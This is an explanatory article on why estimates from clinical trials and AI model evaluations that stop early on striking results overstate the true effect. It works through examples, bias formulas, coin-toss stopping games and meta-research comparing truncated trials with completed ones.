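# Bias in performance estimates from experiments and evaluations stopped early

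## What does it mean for a stopped-early result to be biased?

Researchers usually decide the size of an experiment before it starts, such as 400 patients for a clinical trial or 1,000 questions for a test of an AI model. Many experiments end sooner because someone looked at the results so far and judged them clear enough. If a striking result prompted that decision, the reported effect tends to be larger than the true one. Early results vary by chance, and a stop is more likely when chance has pushed them up, so results that are too high by chance are more common among experiments that stop early than among experiments in general. Medical statisticians have known this for decades and still dispute how much it matters. The same situation now arises in testing AI systems, where an evaluator can watch a running score and end the test once the score looks decisive.

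### Why experiments have interim analyses

An interim analysis, or look, is an examination of the data before the planned end of an experiment. The stopping rule is whatever determines, from the data so far, whether the experiment ends or continues. It may be a formula in the protocol or just a habit of the person watching the data.

In medicine, the first reason for looking at the data early is ethical. If the data already show that one treatment is worse, each further patient assigned to it suffers harm that the investigators could have prevented. Looking early can also save money and time. According to *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2019), guidance from the FDA, the US drug regulator, a single look halfway through a trial can cut the expected number of patients by roughly 15% if the drug works as well as its developers assumed. Individual trials can save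 far more. A Brazilian trial of mechanical clot removal after stroke, described in *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023), planned for 690 patients but stopped at its first look, when 174 had completed follow-up.

Investigators seldom decide alone whether to stop a trial. An outside monitoring board reviews the interim results and recommends whether to continue. Ciolino and her co-authors want boards to treat the statistical rule as a guide and consider it alongside everything else known about the trial. The rule used in practice is therefore often looser than the one in the protocol.

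Trials also stop for futility (the treatment looks unlikely to show a benefit), for harm, or for reasons unrelated to their results, such as lost funding. Catalog of Bias' *Early Stopping Bias*, an entry in an online reference work on errors in health research, says that stopping for unrelated reasons is unlikely to cause bias. Funding can run out whether the interim result is high or low, so these trials are not more likely to stop when chance has inflated the result. Bias arises when the decision to stop depends on the result, and most of the medical dispute concerns truncated trials, meaning randomized trials that stopped early because the treatment appeared beneficial.

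### A trial in two stages

The MUSEC trial tested an oral cannabis extract against muscle stiffness in people with multiple sclerosis. Robertson, Choodari-Oskooei and colleagues (2023), in *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs II*, use it as their worked example. The plan called for 400 patients, half on the extract and half on placebo, with one look after 200. The information fraction at that look, the share of the planned statistical information already in hand, was thus 50%. (In trials that wait for deaths or heart attacks, the count that matters is events, not patients.)

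At the interim look, 27 of 101 patients on the extract reported relief, against 12 of 97 on placebo, a difference of 14.4 percentage points. Dividing that difference by its standard error, which measures how much such a difference typically varies by chance, gives a test statistic of 2.54. Stopping early required 2.80, so the trial continued. At the end, the counts were 42 of 143 and 21 of 134. The difference had fallen to 13.7 points, but the statistic had risen to 2.72, above the 1.98 required at the final analysis. The investigators also reduced the planned total from 400 patients to 300 at the interim look. The calculations below leave out that change, as Robertson and his co-authors do.

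A trial with only one analysis would have needed a statistic of 1.96. If a treatment is worthless, the statistic exceeds 1.96 by chance 2.5% of the time and falls below −1.96 equally often, for a two-sided false positive rate of 5%. A second analysis adds another opportunity for a false positive. If MUSEC had used 1.96 at both analyses, the probability of declaring a worthless extract beneficial would have been about 4% instead of 2.5%. With five evenly spaced analyses at that threshold, the two-sided rate rises from 5% to about 14%.

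Ciolino and colleagues illustrate the danger with a simulated trial in which both groups have a 30% chance of success, so the true difference is zero. About two fifths of the way through, with 143 participants in each group, 45 had succeeded in one group and 29 in the other. The difference was 11 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.042, and a careless investigator might have stopped the trial there. At the planned end, the gap was still 16 people, but this was now a difference of 4.5 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.212.

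Statisticians deal with repeated looks by raising the bar. A boundary is a set of thresholds, one for each look, chosen so that the false positive rate over the whole trial stays at the intended level. Stuart Pocock's boundary, from 1977, uses the same threshold every time: with five looks, a p-value below about 0.016 at each. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a different shape in 1979. Theirs is very strict at first and relaxes until the final test is nearly an ordinary one, at about 0.04. In symbols, it stops the trial at look k of K if

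Z_k ≥ C × √(K/k),

where Z_k is the test statistic at that look and C is the constant that brings the overall false positive rate to its target. For two looks C is 1.98, and 1.98 × √2 gives the 2.80 that MUSEC failed to reach. The Pocock boundary makes early stopping more likely; the O'Brien-Fleming boundary reserves it for very persuasive results. A later refinement, alpha spending, lets the timing and number of looks vary without giving up control of the false positive rate, so long as the interim results themselves do not influence the schedule.

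### A sound test can still give the wrong size

A stopping boundary limits how often an ineffective treatment will appear to work, but it does not guarantee an unbiased estimate of the effect when the treatment does work.

In MUSEC, the stopping boundary was a statistic of 2.80, which corresponds to a difference of about 15.8 points given the standard error at the interim look. If the extract's true benefit is 14 points, a trial that stops at that look must show a difference of at least about 15.8, so every early stop overstates the benefit. This happens even though the false positive rate is exactly what the designers wanted. A stricter boundary would not help, because it would raise the smallest difference at which the trial could stop early.

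The FDA guidance uses the same example, a trial with one look at the data halfway through, to explain false positives and to warn that the conventional estimate would tend to be too high. It gives the same warning about secondary outcomes that are correlated with the main one, even though nobody used them to decide when to stop. The guidance also acknowledges that statisticians have studied biased estimation less than false positives. *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs I* (Robertson, Choodari-Oskooei and colleagues, 2022) similarly reports that most of the research literature concerns error rates and power, the probability of detecting a real effect.

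That emphasis suits the first decision a regulator makes, whether the drug works at all, but it suits later decisions badly. A doctor weighing a drug against its side effects, or a health service weighing it against its price, needs to know how large the benefit is. Asikanius, Wolbers and colleagues (2026), a group from European regulators and drug companies, make this complaint in *Communicating results in trials with multiple hypotheses or adaptive design features*. They observe that people still commonly report the unadjusted figure.

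The final estimate from a truncated trial is a weak check on the interim estimate when most of the patients are in both analyses. In the Brazilian stroke trial, the odds ratio in favour of clot removal was 2.24 at the interim analysis and 2.28 in the final analysis, which included all 221 patients who had entered by the time enrolment closed. Ciolino and her co-authors rightly call the change trivial, but the results of 174 of those patients had triggered the stop, so the final estimate would mostly repeat the interim one, including any effect of chance.

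### Conditional and unconditional bias

Here θ (theta) is the true effect and θ̂ is the trial's reported estimate of it. The naive estimate is the one an analyst would compute if the sample size had been fixed in advance. It may be an ordinary average or a difference between two proportions; more generally, it is the maximum likelihood estimate. The 14.4 and 13.7 points in MUSEC are naive estimates. "Naive" means only that the calculation ignores the stopping rule.

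Bias is a property of a procedure over many imagined repetitions, so nobody can read it off a single result. With E for the average over those repetitions, the basic quantities are

- bias = E(θ̂) − θ, the average error;
- variance = E[(θ̂ − E(θ̂))²], the scatter of the estimates around their own average;
- mean squared error = E[(θ̂ − θ)²] = bias² + variance.

An unbiased estimate is not always the best one, because mean squared error depends on variance as well as bias. An unbiased estimate with a standard deviation of 3 points has a mean squared error of 9. One that runs 1 point too high on average, with a standard deviation of 2.5, has a mean squared error of 7.25 and will usually be closer to the truth. Any method that removes bias from a stopped-early result should therefore also be judged on how much variance it adds.

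For a trial that can stop early there is a further choice, which repetitions to average over. Let T be the stage at which the trial ends. The conditional bias at stage k is

E(θ̂ | T = k) − θ,

the average error among only those repetitions that ended at stage k. The unconditional bias is the average error over all repetitions, whenever they ended. It equals the conditional biases weighted by how often each stage occurs:

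Σ P(T = k) × [E(θ̂ | T = k) − θ].

If the true benefit in the two-stage plan for MUSEC were 14 points, a standard normal approximation implies that about 37% of such trials would stop at the interim look, with naive estimates averaging nearly 20 points. The other 63% would continue, and their estimates would average a little over 12. The conditional bias is almost +6 points for the trials that stop and nearly −2 for those that continue. The average over all the trials is about 15, an unconditional bias of roughly +1. The underestimate in the trials that continue is easy to overlook. It arises because a trial reaches its final analysis only if its first-half results were not strong enough to stop it, and those results stay in the final average.

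A statistician choosing a design has good reason to care about the unconditional bias, because the trial has not happened yet and the method's performance across all possible outcomes matters. Someone pooling many trials is in a similar position. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* notes that weighting studies by their sample size substantially reduces the unconditional bias, while the conditional bias of a single study is harder to deal with. A doctor reading about a trial that stopped at its first look is in a different position, because she knows when it stopped, and the slight underestimates from trials that ran to completion do not correct the estimate she is reading.

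Statisticians disagree about whether to focus on conditional or unconditional bias when reporting a result. An appendix to the preprint *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs II* (2022) collects statements from the literature, including the view that unconditional bias is most useful at the design stage, while conditional bias deserves attention once a trial has stopped, especially if it stopped very early. Robertson and colleagues see value in both but lean slightly towards conditional estimators. Asikanius and colleagues lean towards the unconditional perspective for communicating results, partly because conditional corrections are less precise and can turn an apparent benefit into an apparent harm. They also point out that regulatory guidance calls for little or no bias without distinguishing between the two kinds.

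Much of the later disagreement comes from this gap. The claim that trials with stopping rules are nearly unbiased is usually about unconditional bias, while the claim that trials that stop early give exaggerated estimates is usually about conditional bias. Both can be true of the same set of trials, but people have argued as though they were contradictory.

### The same parts in an AI evaluation

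In AI evaluation, test items take the place of patients, as can repeated runs of the same item, since a language model can answer one question differently each time. The success rate takes the place of the treatment effect, although the difference between two models' scores is a closer match when the aim is to compare them. An evaluator watching a running score takes the place of the monitoring board, and may well be the person who launched the run. Evaluators stop early mostly to reduce cost. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, calculates that 200 tasks with 1,000 items each and five repetitions per item require a million calls to a single model.

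Checking results repeatedly produces extra false positives in agent evaluations, as it does in medicine. *AV-AIVAT* (2026) reports a simulation of game-playing agents in which the true effect was zero. An evaluator who checked an ordinary confidence interval continuously, and stopped the first time it excluded zero, claimed an effect in 61% of 2,000 runs, typically after about 59 hands. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of methods for testing with fewer resources, accordingly requires a valid sequential rule for early stopping to be reliable.

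Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, apply the medical remedy to evaluations almost unchanged. They run test examples in batches, treat the end of each batch as a look, and use Pocock's method to control the false positive rate. Their stopping rules include efficacy and futility, as in a drug trial, and precision-based stopping, which ends data collection when the uncertainty interval is narrow enough, whatever the result. They adjust the significance test and the confidence interval, but the final score is still the naive estimate, the ordinary average of the items run so far.

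## Why does stopping on a good result inflate the estimate?

An evaluator who stops on a good result includes in her estimate whatever luck contributed to it. If she had continued, the later results would have been ordinary on average and would have diluted the effect of that luck. The size of the bias depends on the stopping rule, and for a small experiment it can be calculated exactly by counting the possible outcomes.

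### The ten-then-twenty example

Suppose an AI agent's true success rate on some kind of task is 50%, and the outcomes of the tasks are independent. An evaluator who does not know this rate runs 10 tasks. If the agent succeeds on at least 8, she stops and reports the score. Otherwise she runs 10 more and reports the score on all 20.

Ten tasks can turn out in 2^10 = 1,024 equally likely ways. Exactly 8 successes occur in 45 of them, 9 in 10 of them, and 10 in just one. She therefore stops in 56 cases out of 1,024, or 5.5% of the time. The average number of successes in those cases is

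(45 × 8 + 10 × 9 + 1 × 10) / 56 = 460/56 = 8.21,

so when she stops early she reports 82.1% on average.

That leaves 968 sequences. All 1,024 sequences together contain 5,120 successes, an average of 5 each, and the 56 that led to a stop contain 460 of them. The other 968 therefore contain 4,660 successes, an average of 4.81 each, which is below 5 because the best starts are missing. The second ten tasks add 5 successes on average, whatever happened in the first ten, so a completed run averages 9.81 successes out of 20, or 49.1%.

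The average over all runs, each counted once, is

(56/1,024) × 82.1% + (968/1,024) × 49.1% = 50.9%.

The conditional bias is thus +32.1 percentage points for runs that stop and −0.9 for runs that continue, and the unconditional bias is +0.9.

The successes are counted correctly, and the whole unconditional bias comes from the ten tasks the evaluator skipped in 5.5% of runs. If she had run them after the 56 lucky starts too, they would have added 5 successes on average, and the average score in those cases would have fallen from 82.1% to 66.1%. The average over all runs would then have been exactly 50%. Skipping them raises that average by 5.5% of 16.1 points, or 0.9 points.

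### Why the pooled count is still right

We can total the tasks and successes of 1,024 hypothetical evaluators, one for each possible sequence of successes and failures on the first ten tasks. For each second set of ten tasks, we count 5 successes, the average.

| | Runs | Tasks | Successes | Successes per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped at 10 | 56 | 560 | 460 | 82.1% |
| Completed 20 | 968 | 19,360 | 9,500 | 49.1% |
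| All runs | 1,024 | 19,920 | 9,960 | 50.0% |

The average of the individual scores is 50.9%, but the pooled rate is exactly 50%. Pooling weights each run by its number of tasks rather than equally, so a run that stopped at 10 tasks counts half as much as one that reached 20, and this exactly offsets its inflated score.

The agreement is no accident of the numbers. Let S be the number of successes in a run, N the number of tasks and p the true success rate. Wald's identity, which carries the name of the mathematician Abraham Wald, is

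E[S] = p × E[N].

To see why this holds, consider a single task, say the fifteenth. It adds a success to the total only if the evaluator runs it and the agent succeeds. She decides whether to run it using only the first fourteen results, which are independent of the fifteenth. The probability that she runs task i and the agent succeeds is therefore p × P(N ≥ i). Adding these probabilities over all tasks gives the expected number of successes, and the sum of P(N ≥ i) is the expected number of tasks. In the example, E[N] is 10 + 10 × 968/1,024 = 19.45 and E[S] is half of that, 9.73. The argument requires that E[N] is finite and that the stopping rule uses only results already observed.

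A stopping rule therefore cannot raise the expected number of successes per expected task. It can only change how successes and tasks fall together within runs, and the naive estimate, p̂ = S/N, is sensitive to exactly that. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, turn the identity into a formula for the bias:

E[p̂] − p = −Cov(p̂, N) / E[N].

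When shorter runs tend to have higher scores, the covariance is negative and the bias is positive. In the ten-then-twenty example, the covariance is −0.171, and dividing it by 19.45 and reversing the sign gives the same 0.9-point bias as before. If N is fixed in advance, the covariance and the bias are both zero.

Pooling requires more than one run, and it is exact only for expected totals or in the limit of many runs. An old puzzle asks what share of children are girls if every family keeps having children until it has a girl, and boys and girls are equally likely at each birth. The common answer of half is correct for the expected totals, but the expected share of girls is higher in any finite number of families. *A Common Structure Behind Birth Stopping Rules* (Viana, 2026) gives an exact series for this share, which is 69.3% with one family and 52.5% with ten, and approaches 50% as the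 number of families grows. Pooling reduces the bias faster in the ten-then-twenty example because the stopping rule is milder. With ten runs, the bias of the pooled rate is about 0.05 points.

### Formulas for a two-stage experiment

In larger experiments the estimate follows a normal distribution closely enough that formulas can replace the counting. Let I1 and I2 be the statistical information at the interim look and at the planned end, with θ again the true effect. Information here means one divided by the variance of the estimate, so the standard error at the look is 1/√I1. The experiment stops if the interim test statistic reaches the boundary e. Write

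a = e − θ√I1

for the distance between the boundary and the statistic's expected value, in standard errors. Finally, φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ is the area under it to the left of a given point, so the probability of stopping is 1 − Φ(a).

The conditional bias when the experiment stops at the look is

(1/√I1) × φ(a) / (1 − Φ(a)).

The ratio on the right is the mean of a standard normal variable given that it exceeds a, and the factor 1/√I1 converts that mean into units of the effect.

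When the experiment continues, the conditional bias is

−(√I1/I2) × φ(a) / Φ(a).

The new data are unbiased and dilute the shortfall in the interim data, which have a weight of only I1/I2 in the final estimate.

The unconditional bias is the sum of the two expressions, each weighted by its probability, 1 − Φ(a) for stopping and Φ(a) for continuing. The weights cancel the denominators:

φ(a) × (1/√I1 − √I1/I2) = (I2 − I1)/(I2√I1) × φ(e − θ√I1).

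*Point estimation for adaptive trial designs II* gives the last expression and credits it to the statistician Scott Emerson.

The formulas are close to the exact values even in the ten-then-twenty example, where ten tasks are rather few for a normal approximation. The standard error after ten tasks is 15.8 points. If the boundary is 7.5 successes, halfway between 7 (continue) and 8 (stop), a is 1.58. The formulas give a bias of +31.8 points for runs that stop, −1.0 for those that continue and +0.9 overall, compared with exact values of +32.1, −0.9 and +0.9.

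All three expressions contain θ, the unknown quantity the experiment was meant to find, so an analyst cannot correct the estimate just by subtracting the bias.

### What makes the bias large or small

*Point estimation for adaptive trial designs II* plots these quantities for a trial with one look halfway through, an O'Brien-Fleming boundary and an overall false positive rate of 5%. Effects are in standard deviations of the outcome. The trial stops early if the interim p-value is below 0.0088, which corresponds to e = 2.37. The plots cover trials of 40, 100 and 620 patients, sizes that give 80% power to detect true effects of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. Putting the same design into the formulas, for two of those effects, gives these values:

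| Patients | True effect | Chance of stopping | Bias if stopped | Bias if completed | Unconditional bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.2 | 3% | +1.03 | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 5% | +0.59 | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| 620 | 0.2 | 27% | +0.14 | −0.03 | +0.02 |
| 40 | 0.5 | 10% | +0.78 | −0.05 | +0.04 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 27% | +0.34 | −0.06 | +0.05 |
| 620 | 0.5 | 98% | +0.01 | −0.14 | +0.003 |

For the same true effect, stopping early inflates the estimate much more in a small trial than in a large one. If the true effect is 0.2, a 40-patient trial that stops early will show an effect of 1.23 on average, about six times the truth. This is because, with results from 20 patients, the trial can cross the stopping boundary only if the observed effect is at least 1.06. In a 620-patient trial, an observed effect of 0.27 is enough.

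A large trial can still overstate the effect, though, because the bias depends on the trial's size relative to the effect it is designed to detect. If the true effect in each of the three trials is exactly the one its designers planned for (0.8, 0.5 or 0.2), each trial stops early a little over a quarter of the time, and those early stops overstate the effect by roughly 70%. A conventional power calculation does not prevent this bias.

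Raising the stopping boundary reduces the unconditional bias but increases the conditional bias. In the ten-then-twenty example, suppose the evaluator requires 9 successes to stop instead of 8. She stops only 1.1% of the time, and the unconditional bias falls from 0.9 points to 0.2, but the average score when she stops rises to 90.9%. If she requires only 7 successes, she stops 17% of the time with an average score of 73.9%, and the unconditional bias grows to 2.1 points. The standard medical boundaries differ in the same way. For 100 patients and a true effect of 0.5, Pocock's boundary stops 46% of trials with a conditional bias of 0.25. O'Brien and Fleming's stops 27%, with a larger conditional bias of 0.34 but a smaller unconditional bias.

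Walter, Guyatt and colleagues (2019), in *Randomised trials with provision for early stopping for benefit (or harm)*, reach the same view from their own formulas. They are most concerned about trials that stop when stopping was improbable, and find that the overall bias is usually less than 10% of the true benefit. They also prove that the maximum overall bias is the same for every stopping rule. The two-stage formula makes this less surprising, because the boundary e appears only inside φ, which never exceeds 0.399, its height at zero. For a look at a given time, moving the boundary changes which true effect has the largest overall bias, but not the size of that bias. The maximum occurs when the true effect equals the boundary and the trial has an even chance of stopping.

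An earlier look increases the bias because the estimate rests on less data. In the 100-patient trial with a true effect of 0.5 and the threshold held at 2.37, the conditional bias among trials that stop is 0.65 for a look at an information fraction of 25%, 0.34 at 50% and 0.22 at 75%. The unconditional bias also falls as the look moves later, from 0.06 to 0.05 and then 0.02.

The true effect has the least intuitive influence on the bias. If the ten-then-twenty evaluator tests a much better agent, one that succeeds on 80% of tasks, she stops early 68% of the time and reports 87.1% on average when she does. The conditional bias is only 7 points, but the unconditional bias rises to 2.4 points because she stops so often. Early stops give an average of 82.1% for the agent that succeeds half the time, so a true gap of 30 points between the two agents shrinks to 5 in the scores reported at early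 stops. The early stop itself is informative, since the better agent triggers it about twelve times as often, but the score reported with it does little to show which agent produced it.

People can also misread runs that never reach the boundary. *On Conditional Versus Marginal Bias in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Shin, Rinaldo and Ramdas, 2020) describes a company that tests prototypes of an online service, keeps those whose average revenue crosses a threshold and drops the rest. The measured revenue of the dropped prototypes is too low on average, like the estimates from trials that run to completion. A manager who knows that sequential tests overestimate revenue on average might wrongly conclude that these prototypes are even worse than they looked.

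### When the experimenter can stop at any moment

An experimenter who looks at the results only once, after ten tasks, has a little freedom to choose when to stop. At the other extreme, the experimenter watches every result and may stop after any of them. In medicine, *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting randomized trials, warns that taking unplanned looks at very few events, without statistical guidelines, carries "a high risk of catching the data at a random extreme". The example of a fair coin shows how much this freedom can shift an average.

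Toss the coin until heads first outnumber tails, then record the proportion of heads. Half the time this takes one toss and the proportion is 100%. One time in eight the sequence is tails, heads, heads, for a proportion of 2/3. One time in sixteen it takes five tosses and the proportion is 3/5. In general the game ends after 2k + 1 tosses, with k + 1 heads, with probability

C(2k, k) / [2 × 4^k × (k + 1)],

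where C(2k, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from 2k. Propp (2026), in *Estimating π with a Coin*, multiplies each proportion by its probability and adds them up. The factor k + 1 cancels, leaving

½ × Σ C(2k, k) / [4^k × (2k + 1)] = ½ × arcsin(1) = π/4,

or about 78.5%. The sum happens to be the standard series for the arcsine function.

Wald's identity does not apply to this game because the expected number of tosses is infinite. If it did apply, the average lead at stopping would be zero, but heads always lead by exactly one. Every game ends eventually, but some take extremely long. In a simulation of 1,000 games in SAS's *Estimate pi by tossing coins* (2026), the longest took 526,919 tosses.

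Demanding a bigger lead reduces the bias, though slowly. Bruss and Paindaveine (2025), in *Win Rates at First-Passage Times for Biased Simple Random Walks*, study this rule as a model of someone who reports a success rate on reaching a target, and prove that the average proportion of successes falls towards the true rate as the required lead grows. For a fair coin, the average is 69.3% with a lead of two and 64.4% with a lead of three. Bayesian Spectacles' *A Transcendental Dance* extends the list to a lead of eight, where the average is still 56.1%. By Viana's theorem, the expected proportion in a pool of runs depends only on the sum of the leads they required, so eight pooled fair-coin runs that each stopped at a lead of one also have an expected proportion of 56.1%.

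The bias does not depend on those extremely long games. If the coin lands heads 75% of the time, the expected number of tosses until heads lead is two, and Wald's identity holds again, with 1.5 expected heads in 2 expected tosses. Bruss and Paindaveine's formula still gives an average reported proportion of 90.7%.

A more patient player can do slightly better than one who stops at the first lead. In a problem posed by Yuan-Shih Chow and Herbert Robbins in the 1960s, a player tosses a fair coin, stops at any time, and receives the proportion of heads as the payoff. Häggström and Wästlund (2012), in *Rigorous computer analysis of the Chow-Robbins game*, prove that the best possible rule has an expected payoff between 0.792953 and 0.792956. Under this rule, the player stops after a single head. With 2 heads and 1 tail, the player continues, because the chance of beating 2/3 outweighs the risk,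 which is limited because the player can always wait for the proportion to return to a half. The player stops with 5 heads and 3 tails but continues with 6 and 4. The proportion needed to stop after n tosses approaches ½ + 0.42/√n when n is large.

When the true success rate is 50%, an experimenter who is free to stop at any time can report an average success rate of at most 79.3%. One who simply stops the first time successes outnumber failures already reports an average of 78.5%, so nearly the full bias can arise without a clever stopping rule or any dishonesty.

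Real experiments have a last patient or a spending limit. When the number of tosses is similarly capped, the best stopping rule is easy to compute by backward induction. *An Experimental Mathematics Perspective on the Old, and still Open, Question* (Medina and Zeilberger, 2009) applies this method to the capped game. The calculation starts at the final toss, where the player must accept whatever proportion she has, and works back one toss at a time, comparing the current proportion with the average value of the two possible next positions. Under the best rule, the player's expected proportion is 50% with a cap of one toss, 62.5% with two, and 74.4% with ten.

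With a cap of ten tosses, waiting beyond the first lead no longer helps, so the best rule is to stop there. About 75% of games end that way, with an average proportion of heads of 87.3%. The other 25% run the full ten tosses without heads ever leading, and their average is 34.7%. The cap therefore brings back the unlucky runs that partly offset the lucky ones. It also makes the expected number of tosses finite (about 4.2), so over many capped games total heads divided by total tosses again approaches 50%. But the average of the proportions from each game is still 74.4%, far above 50%, even though no game lasts more than ten tosses.

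### Stopping on poor results

Stopping on a bad result deflates the estimate for the same reason. Suppose the ten-then-twenty evaluator wants to save money on hopeless agents, so she stops after 10 tasks if at most 2 succeed and otherwise runs all 20. For an agent with a true rate of 50%, each average is as far from 50% as in the original example, but on the opposite side. She stops early 5.5% of the time, with an average score of 17.9%. Completed runs average 50.9%, and all runs together average 49.1%. The overall average is too low because she runs ten more tasks after a good start, which dilute it, but none after a bad start.

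If she uses both rules, stopping at either 8 or more or 2 or fewer, the biases cancel for this agent, so the unconditional bias is zero. But in the 11% of runs that she stops early, her score is at least 30 points too high or too low.

An experimenter who moves effort towards the options that look promising is doing something close to stopping on poor results. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) prove in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* that, under common rules for this, each option's average at a fixed time is biased downwards. Their smallest example has two options, which could be two agents that each have a true success rate of 50%. Each agent attempts one task, and the third and last task goes to the agent with the better result, or to agent A if they tie.

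Agent A succeeds on its first task half the time and then always gets the third task, for an average final score of 75%. A quarter of the time both agents fail, A gets the third task, and its final score averages 25%. In the remaining quarter A fails, B succeeds and gets the third task, and A's score stays at 0%. A's average is therefore

½ × 75% + ¼ × 25% + ¼ × 0% = 43.75%.

Agent B is also estimated at 43.75%. Both look worse than they are, even though the experimenter was trying to favour the better one.

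Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo object that the title of that paper could mislead practitioners. The result concerns an option and a time that are both chosen in advance, whereas in practice people often stop once a winner has emerged and then report the winner's average. Their 2019 paper separates the effects of stopping, choosing what to report, and allocating trials. An optimistic stopping rule, under which raising any single result can never make the experiment end later, biases the average upwards. A rule that ends sooner when results are worse biases it downwards. Choosing which option to report because it did well also biases the average upwards, while giving more trials to options that do well biases it downwards. When these effects combine, the net bias can go either way. For lil'UCB, a widely studied algorithm that searches for the best option, Shin and colleagues prove that the reported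 winner's average is always biased upwards.

When a test compares two sources, one stopping rule can make the estimate for one too high and the estimate for the other too low. Shin and colleagues simulate a test that draws from two sources in turn and stops when the first is far enough ahead of the second, or after 200 draws. High results from the first source and low results from the second both bring the test closer to stopping. Over 10,000 repetitions, the first source's average was too high and the second's too low, both when the sources were identical and when the first was truly better. The bias was larger when the first was truly better, because those tests ended sooner and left less data to average out chance results.

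## How much do medical trials stopped early overstate benefit?

The formulas for the bias all require the true effect, which is unknown in medicine. Researchers have therefore measured the exaggeration by comparing trials stopped early with completed trials of the same treatments, and by simulating trials with a true effect they chose. Both methods show that trials stopped early overstate the benefit on average. The size of the overstatement depends mostly on how many events (deaths, heart attacks or other outcomes) the trial had recorded when it stopped.

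### What truncated trials look like

In *Randomized Trials Stopped Early for Benefit*, Montori, Devereaux and colleagues searched the medical literature up to November 2004 and found 143 such trials. Most tested drugs, typically for heart disease, cancer or HIV, and 92 of the 143 appeared in five leading journals. The share of randomized trials in high-impact journals that were stopped early for benefit rose from 0.5% in the early 1990s to 1.2% in 2000–2004.

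The trials that stopped recruiting early had enrolled 63% of their planned patients on average. Among truncated trials, the median follow-up was 13 months and the median number of events was 66. The median relative risk was 0.53, a relative risk reduction of 47%, and a quarter of the trials reported a relative risk of 0.28 or less. Few established treatments reduce risk that much. Beta-blockers, a standard heart drug, have relative risks of 0.65 to 0.85 in trials with tens of thousands of heart patients.

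Montori and colleagues also found that trials with fewer events reported much larger effects. Trials below the median number of events had 28 times the odds of showing a benefit larger than the median, and no trial with more than 195 events had a relative risk below 0.50. The researchers concluded that the effects were implausibly large and that doctors should be sceptical of them.

That pattern is weaker evidence of exaggeration than it looks, because a small trial cannot stop for benefit unless its result is large. In *When (Not) to Stop a Clinical Trial for Benefit*, an editorial in the same issue of the journal, Pocock recommends a stopping threshold of p < 0.001. He calculates that a trial with 66 events can meet it only if they split at least 46 to 20 between the two groups, a risk reduction of 57%. By the same calculation, the minimum reduction is about 38% with 195 events, 26% with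 500 and 19% with 1,000. Small truncated trials would therefore report larger effects than big ones even if every estimate were exactly right.

Pocock's own reason for doubt is that a drug that cuts risk by more than half is highly implausible in most areas of medicine, so luck probably contributed to any trial result that large. He concluded that most of the trials in the review should not have stopped when they did.

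The published reports often omitted information that readers needed to judge the decision to stop. Of the 143 reports, 28 did not give the planned sample size, 45 did not identify the interim analysis at which the trial stopped, 48 did not say whether a stopping rule had informed the decision, and 129 had no analysis adjusted for interim monitoring. Only eight supplied all four items. Ninety trials had crossed a formal stopping boundary, but in 46 there was no boundary or it played no part in the decision. Two trials stopped after an interim analysis although none had been planned. Without knowing the stopping rule, nobody can calculate the bias, even for an assumed true effect.

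### Comparing truncated trials with completed ones

A large effect in a truncated trial may be exaggerated, or the treatment may be excellent. Telling these apart requires an independent estimate of how well each treatment works, which a survey of truncated trials alone cannot provide. *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler, Briel and colleagues, 2010), known as STOPIT-2, used trials of the same question that had not stopped early to get this estimate. It shares several authors with the 2005 survey.

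The researchers began with 195 truncated trials and looked for systematic reviews of the same clinical questions. They found reviews for 79 questions, containing 2,488 trials. Of these, 22 were truncated trials that the original search had missed. The researchers discarded 2,012 others because they were too different from the truncated trial or their randomization was unclear, and 30 more because their reports lacked the data to calculate a relative risk. This left 424 completed trials to compare with 91 truncated ones, on 63 questions.

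Because so many trials were discarded, the comparison depends heavily on who decided which were similar enough. A reviewer who can see the results might, without meaning to, find reasons to reject the completed trials that agree with the truncated one. The study's protocol, *Stopping randomized trials early for benefit* (Briel, Lane and colleagues, 2009), guards against this by having a separate team black out every passage that revealed the size of the effect. Two reviewers with relevant clinical expertise then independently compared each trial with the truncated trial on its patients, treatment, control and outcome, rating each of these as more or less identical, similar or only broadly similar. A third reviewer stepped in when their ratings were far apart.

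For each question, Bassler and colleagues divided the relative risk in the truncated trials by the pooled relative risk in the completed trials. A ratio below 1 means the truncated trials showed more benefit. The ratio was 1 or less for 55 of the 63 questions, and its weighted average was 0.71 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 0.77).

A ratio of 0.71 does not translate into a single percentage by which truncated trials exaggerate benefit, because the exaggeration is proportionally larger for less effective treatments. If the completed trials of a drug give a relative risk of 0.80, a 20% reduction in risk, a truncated trial of the same drug would on average give 0.80 × 0.71 = 0.57, a 43% reduction and more than double the benefit. If the completed trials give a relative risk of 0.50, the average reduction would grow only from 50% to about 64%. If they show no effect, with a relative risk of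 1.0, a truncated trial would still show a 29% reduction on average.

In 39 of the 63 comparisons, the pooled completed trials did not show a statistically significant benefit, even though every truncated trial had stopped because the treatment seemed to work. Some of those 39 treatments may still be effective, because some of the pooled estimates were based on very little data. For one question, the only completed trial had 17 events, and the confidence interval for its relative risk ran from 0.34 to 2.24.

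### What predicts the size of the gap

The ratio varied considerably between questions. To find out why, Bassler and colleagues used meta-regression, a regression whose data points are the results of studies or groups of studies rather than of individual patients. They tested whether the logarithm of the ratio was related to the number of events in the truncated trial and to whether the trial had a formal stopping rule.

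Taken alone, the number of events and the presence of a formal stopping rule each predicted the ratio, and trials with a formal rule were closer to the completed trials. When both were in the model, only the number of events still predicted the ratio. A rule that permits a stop after 50 events evidently gives little protection. The ratio rose by about 2% with each additional 100 events. At that rate, a trial at the average ratio of 0.71 would reach 0.78 with 500 additional events, 0.87 with 1,000, and 1, where the gap disappears, with about 1,700. The two variables together explained only about a quarter of the variation, so the number of events is a rough guide for any particular trial.

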